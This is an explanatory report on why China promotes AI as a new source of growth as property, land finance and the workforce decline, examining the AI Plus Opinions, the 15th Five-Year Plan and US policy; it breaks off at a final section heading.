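# AI as a source of economic growth in Chinese policy, and the evidence that deploying it pays

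## Why China is looking for new sources of growth

China's government promotes artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to make the economy more productive. Its national AI Plus programme, announced in 2024, covers factories, farms, schools, hospitals and public offices. The policy is a response to slowing growth. For about four decades China grew by building homes and infrastructure, moving rural workers into low-wage city jobs, and exporting manufactured goods. Home building has been contracting since 2021 and the working-age population is falling, so officials want other sources of growth.

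China's economy has slowed only gently so far. Gross domestic product (GDP) rose 5.0% in 2025 and 4.6% in the first nine months of 2026, according to official figures in *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. The 2026 figure is within the government's target of 4.5% to 5% for the year. But over those nine months retail sales of goods grew only 1.1%, and investment in property development fell 20.6%, the latter according to Xinhua's *Major Chinese cities report narrowed home price declines in September* (2026). Net exports supplied 1.6 of the 5.0 percentage points of growth in 2025, and trading partners may not tolerate so large a share for long.

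### Property and land finance

Real estate and infrastructure together made up 31.7% of Chinese GDP in 2021, down from a peak of 34% in 2015. The American figure is about 19%. These estimates come from work by the economists Kenneth Rogoff and Yuanchen Yang, summarised in Stanford SCCEI's *Overbuilt?*. By 2021 China had 49 square metres of floor space per person, about as much as Britain or France, and nearly 80% of the housing was in smaller, poorer cities that people were leaving. Rogoff and Yang followed individual cities from 2000 to 2022 and found that property investment still raised a city's growth at the end of that period, but by less as the housing stock grew. They calculate that a city with the average housing stock of 2020 would grow 2.2 percentage points a year more slowly than one with the average stock of 2010.

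Local governments had their own reason to keep building. The state owns urban land in China, and cities raise money by selling developers the right to use a plot for a fixed term. They also borrow on the expectation of further sales, often through state-owned companies called local government financing vehicles. Under this system, known as land finance, the money pays for roads, rail lines and sewers, which make the next plot worth more. In 2020 land sales supplied 30% of revenue in the four richest cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen), 46% in second-tier cities and up to 43% in lower-tier cities.

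The arrangement depends on developers' demand for land, which has fallen sharply since mid-2021. Annual property sales fell from 18 trillion yuan in 2021 to about 8 trillion in 2025 (Miao, 2026, *China's Emerging Economic Engine*), and housing investment has halved as a share of GDP since 2020. Local governments' income from land peaked at 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021. After four double-digit falls in a row, it was 4.15 trillion in 2025 (Chen, 2026, *Chinese Local Gov'ts Log Double-Digit Drop in Income From Land Sales*). Finance ministry figures for January to October 2026 show a further drop of 25.8%, to 1.85 trillion (Chen, 2026, *逼近20万亿元！详解前10月全国财政数据*).

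The debts did not shrink along with the income. Beijing has acknowledged 14.3 trillion yuan of "hidden" local debt and is refinancing 10 trillion of it. In the *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the financing vehicles' debt at about four times the official hidden-debt figure. Chinese officials reject that count because it includes borrowing they regard as commercial. On either count, many local governments now have less money for the public works that used to support growth. The IMF staff also find that falling house prices made homeowners save more and spend less.

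Home prices may be close to a floor in the biggest cities. New homes in the four first-tier cities cost only 0.1% less in October 2026 than a year earlier, while those in third-tier cities cost 3.6% less, according to Xinhua's *Major Chinese cities continue to see narrowed home price declines in October* (2026). But in late August 2026 the government moved to end the pre-sale system, under which developers collected buyers' money long before finishing their homes. This hurts land revenue because it leaves developers with less cash to bid for plots. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *إصلاح الإسكان في الصين يفاقم أزمة إيرادات مبيعات الأراضي* (2026) describes a Beijing auction of a plot worth at least a billion dollars. Three developers had shown interest, but only one turned up ready to bid, and the city called off the sale.

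A recovery in property prices would not bring back the old growth. Chinese officials are more hopeful about property than the IMF, but they told IMF staff that they also expect a smaller housing market in the long run because urbanisation is slowing.

### A shrinking workforce

Cheap labour came largely from the countryside. China still has 301 million migrant workers, but their number grew by only 0.5% in 2025, and 68% of the population already lives in towns and cities. These figures are from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

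China's population fell by 3.4 million in 2025, to 1.405 billion, with 7.9 million births and 11.3 million deaths. In 2019 there were 14.7 million births. The number of people aged 16 to 59, China's definition of working age, fell by 6.6 million to 851 million, while the number over 60 rose by 13 million, according to *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. People aged 60 and over are now 23% of the population. *The AI Plus initiative*, a note from Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, gives a forecast of 32.5% by 2035.

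Nearly everyone who will be of working age in 2035 has already been born, so a rise in births would come too late to help meet the targets discussed below. Raising the retirement age helps more. The government is raising it by three to five years, depending on sex and occupation, over 15 years, and IMF staff estimate that this adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth between 2025 and 2030. China has no general shortage of workers today (youth unemployment was 16.5% in December 2025), so the demographic argument for AI is about the coming decades.

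### Growth accounting and "new quality productive forces"

Economists use a method called growth accounting to separate the sources of growth. Suppose a factory with 100 workers makes 1,000 chairs a day. If the owner hires another 100 workers and buys them the same machines, output doubles to 2,000 chairs, but the factory is no more efficient. If the owner instead keeps the same workers, hours and machines, reorganises the line, and gets 1,100 chairs, the 10% gain cannot come from extra labour or capital. It is growth in total factor productivity, the output growth left over after counting growth in labour and capital.

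For a whole economy the sum looks like this:

growth in output = (capital's share of income × growth in capital) + (labour's share × growth in labour) + growth in total factor productivity

Suppose, for illustration, that both shares are one half. China's working-age population fell by about 0.8% in 2025, and a workforce shrinking at that rate would take 0.4 percentage points off growth. If the stock of buildings and machines grows 6% a year, it adds 3 points, so an economy that wants to grow 4.2% needs another 1.6 points from total factor productivity. Capital grows more slowly when there are fewer worthwhile things to build, and productivity then has to contribute more, which is broadly China's difficulty. If capital grew only 4% a year, the same economy would need 2.6 points from productivity.

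Total factor productivity is calculated as a remainder, so it also includes the effects of better schooling, idle capacity and statistical errors. It differs from output per worker, which rose 6.1% in China in 2025. Output per worker can rise because workers have more expensive machines, even if labour and capital together are used no more efficiently.

"New quality productive forces" is the official phrase for growth that comes from technology and efficiency rather than from more labour, land and capital. Xi Jinping, China's leader, said in April 2025 that these forces must have "a more prominent strategic position" in the plan for 2026 to 2030. Trivium China interprets the phrase as a strategy to raise total factor productivity. This is not an official definition, and officials often use the phrase more loosely, for a group of favoured industries. The statistics bureau reports the growth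 of high-tech manufacturing (9.4% in 2025) and the output of service robots and computer servers under this heading.

The looser usage obscures the fact that an industry can produce many more robots the way the chair factory doubled its output, by adding workers and machines. Subsidies make this more likely. IMF staff estimate that support for favoured industries costs about 4% of GDP a year and lowers GDP by about 2% by drawing labour and capital into less productive uses. Chinese officials think the first figure is too high because it extrapolates from listed companies, which receive relatively more support. Even much less support would be a reason not to treat high-tech output as proof of efficiency.

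### How much growth China needs

In its February 2026 baseline, the IMF forecasts that Chinese growth will fall from 5.0% in 2025 to 4.5% in 2026, 4.0% in 2027, 3.9% in 2028, 3.7% in 2029 and 3.4% in 2030. IMF staff attribute the slowdown to a declining labour force, lower returns to investment, and slower productivity growth as China catches up with the most advanced economies. They assume no concerted reform, and they list gains from AI among the things that could raise growth above this path. So far the growth forecast for 2026 looks about right, but the staff also expected producer prices to keep falling, whereas Chen reports that rising producer prices have been increasing tax receipts.

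Chinese officials told the IMF that they expect faster growth and that an average of 4.2% a year through 2035 would meet their goal of making China a "mid-level developed economy". They count on better education to offset the smaller workforce and on wide use of AI to raise productivity significantly.

The exact official figure is 4.17% a year, from a study guide that Party authorities published in November 2025. Li explains the derivation in *China names GDP benchmark for headline target*. The guide sets the income threshold at about $20,000 per person, roughly twice China's level in 2020, and assumes that the population shrinks by 0.2% a year. The arithmetic is correct, since growth averaged 5.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and another ten years at 4.17% with a slowly falling population would bring output per person to almost exactly double its 2020 level.

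A figure of 4.5% also circulates, but it seems to apply to a shorter period. Trivium China gave it in August 2025 as the minimum average through 2035, but by November its *China aiming for minimum 4.17% average annual growth over next decade* (2025) had the lower number. Yang Weimin, a former senior official, spoke that month of at least 4.5% over the next five years and 4.17% over the next ten, according to MNI's *China Needs 4.5% GDP Growth In Next Five Years* (2025). The two figures are compatible, because after five years at 4.5%, growth would have to average only 3.8% over the following five to meet the 2035 goal, so 4.17% is the right figure for the whole period.

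The goal is demanding relative to the IMF's baseline, in which growth averages 3.9% from 2026 to 2030 and is 3.4% in 2030. To reach the goal on time, China would then have to speed up to about 4.4% a year in the early 2030s. In 2030 alone, the shortfall is nearly 0.8 percentage points. That gap gives a sense of how much growth new sources would have to add, though reform, schooling and other technologies can contribute as well as AI.

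### Who sets policy, and how binding it is

China publishes its policy in a sequence of documents that differ in weight, and a calculation in a study guide carries much less weight than a legal target. The Party's proposals for the new five-year plan contain no growth number. The plan, which went to the legislature in March 2026, has only the goal of keeping growth in an "appropriate range", with the rate to be settled year by year, according to Xinhua's *China unveils major development targets for 2026-2030* (2026).

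| Document | Who issues it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals for a five-year plan | The Communist Party's Central Committee | Set the direction that every later document follows |
| Five-year plan | The State Council (the cabinet) drafts it and the legislature approves it | Sets national targets, such as a rise of at least 7% a year in research spending |
| Government work report | The premier presents it to the legislature each March | Sets the year's growth target and names new programmes |
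| State Council "opinion" | The State Council | Tells ministries and provinces what to pursue in one field |
| Ministry and local plans | The planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission), the industry ministry, provinces and cities | Supply the projects, deadlines and money |

AI Plus followed this sequence. It first appeared in the 2024 work report. In August 2025 the State Council issued a detailed opinion, and the planning agency published an explanation alongside it.

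The AI Plus opinion is a type of document that China's Legislation Law does not list among the forms of law, and a company breaks no rule by ignoring it. Five-year plans carry more authority. Officials must meet the plans' binding targets, but growth has long been an expected target, which states what the government hopes the economy will do.

Opinions influence local officials because their superiors in the Party appoint and promote them, which gives them good reason to show results in whatever field the centre has named. Central priorities also guide subsidies. Chinese officials told the IMF that they intend to cut "illegal" local subsidies, meaning those that do not match national priorities, and to keep supporting new priority sectors. A central document that names AI as a priority therefore helps determine which local spending is safe from these cuts.

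This way of governing can build an industry very quickly, and it tends to build the same one in many places at once. The IMF staff credit competition between local governments with much of China's innovation and growth, and blame their industrial policies for overinvestment and duplication. The usual result is now called "involution", price competition so severe that an industry expands while its profits vanish. Officials see it in steel and glass, and also in solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles, the industries that were supposed to replace property. China had 487 makers of electric vehicles in 2018, and Miao notes that only about one in ten was still selling passenger cars five years later.

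Involution is a problem in particular industries rather than all of them, although the national figures for 2025 suggest a wider problem. Industrial output rose 5.9%, while producer prices fell 2.6% and industrial profits grew just 0.6%. But a collapse in mining profits accounts for much of the weak profit growth, and manufacturers' profits rose 5.0%. Through its "anti-involution" campaign, the government is trying to restrain local subsidies, raise product standards and get companies to agree to cut capacity and raise prices. The IMF staff would prefer failing companies to close.

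Involution can also limit what a company earns from AI. If a factory uses AI to cut the cost of each product by ten yuan, it earns an extra ten yuan per product only until its rivals do the same and the price falls by ten yuan. The economy is then more productive, but the factory makes no more money than before.

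## What Chinese officials and company leaders say AI is for

Chinese officials have described AI as a source of economic growth for about ten years. Their early plans set targets for the size of the AI industry itself. Since 2024 they have put more weight on diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use by firms, public bodies and households. A country can gain much from using AI and little from selling it, or the reverse, so the gains from each need separate evidence.

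### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

The Chinese government presented AI as a source of growth before the property downturn. In May 2016 it published a three-year AI plan under "Internet Plus", its campaign to bring the internet into every industry. One stated purpose was to "cultivate new momentum for economic development", according to *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

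The State Council followed in July 2017 with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as *Full Translation* (2017) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The State Council called AI "a new engine of economic development" and linked it to the "new normal", the official term for slower growth after the boom years. Growth was one of several reasons for the plan, and the opening pages cover international competition and national security before the economy. Population ageing comes later, as a problem for public services such as health care and pensions.

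The plan had three stages, each with targets for the size of the industry:

| By | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | more than 150 billion yuan | more than 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | more than 400 billion yuan | more than 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | more than 1 trillion yuan | more than 10 trillion yuan |

The core industry would have to grow by about 21% a year to get from the 2020 figure to the 2030 figure. China planned to lead in some AI technologies by 2025 and across the field by 2030, so the headline of Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) is slightly wrong about the timetable.

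Caixin describes the core target for 2030 as annual revenue, which is larger than the industry's contribution to GDP. If a company buys chips for 60 yuan, builds them into a server and sells it for 100 yuan, it records 100 yuan of revenue but adds only 40 yuan to GDP. The targets also leave out most of what users gain. If a steelworks pays 2 million yuan for software that saves it 10 million yuan of coal, the figures above include the 2 million yuan as AI industry revenue but not the other 8 million yuan of benefit. The State Council expected AI to raise productivity "substantially" in manufacturing, farming, logistics and other industries, but its timetable has no number for that.

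Xi Jinping linked AI more closely to productivity in October 2018, when the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI. At these sessions an expert lectures to the leadership, and lower officials learn from the published summary what the leadership cares about. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Xi said that China was moving from high-speed growth to "high-quality development" and changing its growth drivers, and that it urgently needed major innovations such as AI. He wanted AI to "raise the productivity of all factors", a phrase that can also be translated as raising total factor productivity. He also compared AI to the lead goose of a flock, which draws the others along behind it. China Daily reported the session under the headline *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (2018).

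AI Plus appeared in the government work report of March 2024. Trivium China's *Beijing teases new AI Plus initiative in Government Work Report* (2024) admits that the name was new even to people who follow Chinese technology policy for a living. The work report gave few details. According to Global Times' *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024), the initiative was to promote the digital economy, alongside more research on big data and AI. A summary from Shenzhen Government Online (2024) lists it under "new quality productive forces", with hydrogen power, new materials and commercial spaceflight. A week later, Premier Li Qiang visited several technology companies, including the search and AI company Baidu and the chip-equipment maker Naura. He called AI an important engine of new quality productive forces, China Daily (2024) reported.

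By the next work report, in March 2025, the government had a clearer idea of where China's advantage lay. It wanted to combine digital technology with the country's manufacturing and large market, according to gov.cn's *Chinese robots show skills* (2025). It named connected cars, AI phones and computers, and robots, all of which Chinese factories can make in large numbers. Chen Changsheng, an official who helped draft the report, gave much the same explanation, according to China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative*.

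Xi returned to the subject in April 2025, at only the second Politburo study session on AI, and talked more about chips and less about growth than he had in 2018. According to Xinhua's summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for self-reliance in high-end chips and basic software, and for a strong orientation towards applications. He wanted AI to help upgrade traditional industries and open the way for new ones. The summary does not mention total factor productivity, which he had mentioned in 2018. Economic growth is one of several reasons the leadership wants AI, and at this session it received less attention than independence from foreign technology.

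### The AI Plus Opinions of August 2025

The State Council (2025) set out the content of the AI Plus initiative in its Opinions, released on 26 August 2025. The Opinions cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025) also lists eight kinds of support, including models, data, computing power and trained people. Some of the fields have little to do with growth. Under governance, for example, the State Council wants AI used in disaster warning, policing and environmental monitoring.

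The timetable again has three stages, but its numerical targets, unlike those of 2017, are for how widely AI is used. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks of several steps with little supervision) is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is to have "fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society.

The State Council did not define the penetration rate, so it is unclear how to measure it. The rate might be a share of people, households or firms, and it combines devices and agents. *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, takes the target to mean more than 70% of people in China, and compares the expected speed of adoption with the spread of mobile payments between 2015 and 2018. On that reading, people who replace an old phone with one that has AI functions might bring China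 closer to the target without working any differently, while a factory that cuts its energy use with a single scheduling program would hardly affect it.

The strongest economic statement in the Opinions is that the intelligent economy will be "a major growth pole" by 2030. The English summary on the government's website, China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), has "a significant growth driver". Neither phrase comes with a share of GDP or a number of percentage points of growth, and neither implies that AI would be the main driver of growth, since an economy can have several major ones.

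The State Council wants industrial companies to use AI at every stage, from design and pilot testing to production and after-sales service. It wants farmers to use AI in breeding, drones and machinery, and service companies to use it in finance, law, transport and trade. The State Council also distinguishes existing firms that adopt AI from "AI-native" firms, which build their business around AI from the start.

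The section on consumption, titled "Consumption Quality Improvement", covers connected cars, AI phones, household robots, smart home devices and wearables, as well as services such as digital assistants and companionship software. The State Council hopes for growth in "cognitive and emotional consumption". The section deals only with what companies could offer. Whether households have the money or confidence to buy these products and services depends on other policies.

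In the Opinions, the State Council says it wants agents to fill posts where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and it expects AI to create new jobs. It also wants officials to use AI to assess risks to employment, and to steer innovation towards fields that create many jobs "to mitigate employment impacts". It therefore expects some workers to lose out, but it gives no estimate of how many.

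A clause on finance provides for more public money, government purchasing and "patient capital", meaning funds that can wait years for a return. The State Council also wants better ways to evaluate state investments in AI, share their risks and let investors sell their stakes. Another clause calls for tolerance of failed trials. That is sensible because many early projects in a new technology will fail, but it makes waste harder to distinguish from experiment. The central government is somewhat worried about waste in general, and in the 2026 work report it promises to curb "inefficient and ineffective investment".

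Three days after the release, the planning agency held a press conference. According to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, the agency presented AI Plus alongside a list of current problems: instability abroad, weak household spending, fiercer competition between companies and lower returns on investment. At about the same time, agency officials told China Daily (2025) that shared testing centres would make it easier for firms to adopt AI, and that the government would support AI consumer products. One of them, Huo Fupeng, said that AI would help "optimize consumption structure", which is a modest claim because it concerns what people buy rather than how much they spend.

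### The plans that followed

Ministries then wrote plans for particular sectors. The industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other bodies posted the most detailed one, for manufacturing, in January 2026. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) describes AI as a key variable in industrial upgrading. By 2027 the ministries want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models. They also want 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 typical uses that other firms can copy, and 1,000 companies to serve as examples.

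Much of this plan applies AI to ordinary factory problems: scheduling production, inspecting goods with cameras, predicting machine breakdowns, and forecasting sales so that firms hold less stock. Each of these could save money. For example, a factory that knows a bearing is wearing out can replace it at the weekend instead of stopping the line during the week. But the 2027 targets are for numbers of models, agents and examples, so an official could meet all of them without showing that any factory had cut its costs.

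Under the plan, local governments may give hesitant firms "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which pay part of the cost of computing power and AI models. State-owned companies under the central government are to go first and open their operations to trials. A similar plan for energy, also translated by CSET, aims to have a preliminary system for combining AI and energy by 2027.

AI has a larger place in the 15th Five-Year Plan. The English text, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, comes from EUCLERA, a technical assistance project on Chinese legal reform. In the plan, the government admits that moving to new growth drivers is a "formidable" task and that China has strong supply and weak demand. It promises to expand AI Plus and to gain an advantage in the industrial use of AI. The plan also has a phrase about exploring ways towards artificial general intelligence (AGI),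 AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The AI Plus Opinions do not mention AGI.

None of the plan's 20 main indicators measures AI or its effect on growth. The closest is the share of GDP that comes from "core industries of the digital economy", which is to rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. To reach that target, these industries would have to grow about three percentage points a year faster than GDP. The category is much broader than AI, and the indicator, like the 2017 targets, measures producers rather than users.

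Premier Li Qiang's *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026) places AI under the task of fostering new growth drivers. In it, Li promised new forms of "smart economy" (also translated as "intelligent economy"). The term had not appeared in a work report before, although it was in the 2017 plan. He also called for faster use of agents, "large-scale commercial application" of AI in important industries, and very large computing clusters. Huang Qunhui, an economist who advises the government, told China Daily (2026) that the smart economy consists of old industries that adopt AI and new ones that could not exist without it. The newspaper also reported that more than 30% of larger manufacturers were using AI by the end of 2025.

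### Four claims about growth

Across these documents, officials say that AI raises productivity, upgrades old industries, creates new demand and makes up for a shrinking workforce. They often make these claims in the same paragraph, but any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The claim that AI raises productivity has the clearest official backing. Xi made it in 2018, and Xu Qiang, who heads the State Information Center, a government research body, said in August 2025 that AI Plus would help raise total factor productivity (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst*, 2025). Officials told the IMF the same. The Five-Year Plan's target, however, is only for total factor productivity to "rise steadily", and the government does not say how much of the rise should come from AI.

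The plan does have an indicator for output per worker, which is to grow faster than GDP. Output per worker grows faster than GDP whenever the number of people working falls. In 2025 it grew 1.1 percentage points faster, which implies that about 1% fewer people were working. If the workforce keeps shrinking, China will meet this target even if AI contributes nothing.

The claim about old industries is more specific and probably easier to test. Weng Xi, a professor at Peking University, gave steel, textiles and equipment manufacturing as examples in the same article as Xu. He expects AI to improve efficiency and lower energy use and costs. A ministry can check whether a steelworks uses less coal per tonne of steel after it installs a new control system. The benefit to the whole economy is less certain. China already makes more steel than it can sell at a profit, and the Five-Year Plan calls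 for inefficient plants to close. AI will make the industry more productive if it helps the better plants take over the work of the worse ones, but it may worsen the price war if it helps every plant make more steel.

Of the four claims, the claim that AI will create new demand best fits China's immediate problem, since the government says that supply is strong and demand is weak. It is also the least developed. A family that buys an AI phone instead of an ordinary one spends more only if the AI phone costs more, and it may then spend less on something else. For total demand to rise, households have to save less or earn more. The premier takes roughly this approach to consumption in the 2026 work report. He offers a plan to raise incomes, 250 billion yuan of bonds to subsidise trade-ins of old goods for new ones, and another 100 billion yuan for measures such as cheaper loans. AI products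 may add a little to demand, but he does not rely on them.

Higher productivity could even widen the gap between supply and demand, because companies can produce more with the same staff and demand may not keep up. The Five-Year Plan partly addresses this with its goal that pay should rise in line with output per worker, which would let workers buy more of what they make. That goal covers the whole economy, and the AI chapters contain no mechanism for achieving it.

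The claim that AI can make up for a smaller workforce has the least support in the official documents, though outside analysts often make it. The AI Plus Opinions and the Five-Year Plan each have only a line about using AI or robots where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. When officials discussed the smaller workforce with the IMF, they offered better education, not AI, as the remedy. Higher productivity can offset the effect of fewer workers on overall growth, but it won't help a village that has no nurse unless AI can do part of a nurse's job.

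Officials are also trying to keep people in work. The Five-Year Plan sets an urban unemployment target of less than 5.5%, and in the 2026 work report the premier promised measures to help employment adapt to AI. If AI arrives quickly, it could displace workers years before the labor shortage it is supposed to relieve begins.

### Whether officials name property

The official documents do not call AI China's replacement for property, though they come close and the description is common. The 2017 plan and Xi's 2018 speech could hardly have done so, since property was still booming. The AI Plus Opinions mention real estate only as one of several everyday services that AI could improve, and in a clause on smart homes.

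The Five-Year Plan and the 2026 work report cover AI and property separately. The plan puts AI in its part on a digital China, while property has a chapter in the part on people's livelihoods and appears again among financial risks. The work report puts AI under new growth drivers and property under the prevention of risk. Officials constantly speak of moving from old growth drivers to new ones, but they do not list the old ones. Weng used the same expression about AI Plus, and his examples of old industries were ones that AI would improve rather than replace.

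The explicit comparison between AI and property comes from commentators. Geopolitechs writes that property and the internet drove China's growth for decades and that the intelligent economy will do so in the next one. This is a reasonable inference, because the government says it needs new drivers of growth, property has clearly failed as one, and AI is a prominent candidate. But officials would probably reject part of it. They are still trying to stabilise the property market, and the Five-Year Plan includes housing among the big purchases that should support consumption.

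Property also brought in money for local governments through land sales, and nobody in these documents expects AI to do the same. The premier's remedies for the budget problems that followed are more transfers from the central government, new sources of local tax and the refinancing of hidden debts. AI could produce growth and still leave local governments short of money.

### Where companies' motives differ

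Companies adopt AI to earn a profit, which can conflict with what the state wants, most plainly on employment. The State Council's 2017 plan promised to study AI's effect on jobs. When it was published, Caixin reported that business leaders were already forecasting cuts in headcount. A company that replaces ten clerks with software saves ten salaries, but the economy gains much less if the clerks stay unemployed, and the government may have to support them.

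Companies that sell AI have another interest. Vouchers for computing power lower a factory's costs, but the money goes to whoever supplies the computing. The ministries behind the manufacturing plan also want two or three companies with enough global influence to dominate the networks of firms around them. This would be very profitable for those companies, though their customers might prefer more suppliers.

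The state's wish for self-reliance can cost companies money too. Companies want the best-value chips, wherever they are made, while the industry ministry wants a "secure and reliable" supply of core technology by 2027. If Chinese chips are slower or more expensive, buyers pay for a security benefit that goes mainly to the country. The State Council also encourages developers to release AI models openly. This helps small factories that could not afford to build their own, but the developers then have to earn money in some other way, such as by renting out computing power.

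State-owned companies, by contrast, answer to the government that set the targets, so their managers may have reason to install AI even where it does not pay, particularly if officials need examples to report. The premier complained in the 2026 work report that some officials "work for show". An AI system installed mainly to show visitors would still count towards the 500 typical uses or the 1,000 model companies. A private factory that spends its own money on AI, and later buys more, is therefore better evidence that the technology pays than a state-owned one that was told to adopt it first.

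## How American and European policy statements compare

The United States also expects AI to make it richer, but its government talks about AI chiefly as a race with China. The White House set out its aims in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, a month before China's AI Plus Opinions. Many analysts conclude, partly correctly, that the United States wants to build the most powerful AI while China wants to use AI throughout its economy. But American officials also want people to use AI widely, and Chinese leaders have security aims that they mostly set out in other documents.

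### The two plans side by side

The table compares the Action Plan with the AI Plus Opinions, formally the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025).

| | AI Plus Opinions (China) | AI Action Plan (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | An "intelligent economy" by 2035 | "Global dominance" in AI |
| Named rival | None | China |
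| Security | One clause on national security and a section on the safety of AI systems | Export controls, military use of AI, secure data centres, tests for dangerous abilities |
| Most advanced models | Basic research, better chips, very large computing clusters | "The most powerful AI systems in the world" |
| Measure of success | Penetration rates of 70% and 90% | The largest AI ecosystem, with no numerical target |

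Three officials signed the Action Plan, including Marco Rubio as national security adviser. They argue that whichever country has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. In China, the State Council told its economic planning agency to coordinate AI Plus. Which agency runs a programme is probably better evidence of its purpose than the rhetoric, though the White House also gives many of the plan's tasks to the Commerce Department.

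The White House plan mentions China's fast-growing power grid, the censorship in its AI models and its companies' influence on international standards. Alvin Graylin wrongly writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the plan does not mention China. The State Council names no rival and does not discuss competition between countries, as American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* points out. But China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 refers to "fierce international competition" and the growing threat of "hegemony and power politics", as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*. These are familiar Chinese complaints about the United States.

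The State Council gives national security one clause in the Opinions, asking officials to become better at using AI to maintain and shape it. The White House devotes much of its plan to the subject. It wants to check where advanced chips end up, restrict exports of more parts for chipmaking machines, and test whether new models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. Ford (2025) writes in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the administration treats AI dominance as fundamental to national security.

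Part of this difference arises because the White House covers industry, diplomacy and the armed forces in one document, while China spreads them over several. The Five-Year Plan has separate parts on national security and the military. In it, according to the defence publisher Janes, the government prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous weapons. The Action Plan looks less unusual when compared with the whole Five-Year Plan.

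The White House also promises growth, in grander language than Beijing's. It expects AI to bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. Its more concrete expectations are that AI will raise productivity and create new industries and well-paid jobs. Like the State Council, it gives no figure for the extra growth.

The White House also thinks that slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, now holds the country back more than any shortage of models. It says health care is particularly slow because people distrust or do not understand the technology, regulation is complicated and there are no clear standards for managing risk. Its remedies include places where companies can test AI with regulators' help, national standards and training for workers. Chinese planners have similar worries and propose some of the same remedies. The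 White House also wants agencies to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as health care and farming. Those measurements would be better evidence of AI's effect on growth than a penetration rate is.

The governments differ more in their methods. The White House mostly wants to remove rules so that private companies can build and sell AI, whereas the State Council gives instructions to ministries and provinces. According to American Affairs, China regulates algorithms closely but subsidises data centres and computing power, while the United States regulates software lightly but has many legal obstacles to building data centres and power lines. Much of the Action Plan is meant to remove these obstacles.

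The American and Chinese governments both want foreigners to use their AI. The White House wants to sell allies complete packages of chips, models and applications so that they don't buy from America's rivals. Janet Egan describes this as a change of approach in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary from a Washington research institute. The Biden administration had relied on restricting chip exports, and its last proposal annoyed allies. China's State Council describes AI as an "international public good" and promises to help poorer countries develop it.

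Some Chinese advocates are blunter about markets. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University, urges China to grab market share in third countries as cheaply as possible, and at a loss if necessary. Di often talks to officials but does not speak for the government. His proposal might win China influence, but it would not do much for growth, at least while the losses lasted.

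### American policy since the Action Plan

In 2026 Washington became more concerned with the most powerful models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the American AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of its new model. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

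The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* contrasts the American debate about reviewing models before release with China's interest in getting AI into production. The contrast is weaker than it looks because, as Graylin notes, Chinese models already go through government review before the public can use them. Both governments now treat a powerful model as more than an ordinary commercial product.

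The other new American concern is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

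The second view seems more likely. Chinese laboratories have published technical innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine, and distillation can improve a model only so far. However, Beijing has done little to discourage distillation. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) notes that Chinese leaders press companies to use domestic chips but have not applied the same pressure to training methods.

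Distillation is weak evidence of what China wants AI for, because a laboratory hoping to build AGI would want to learn from the best models, and so would a company that only wanted a cheap model good enough to run a call centre.

### The argument that the two countries are in different races

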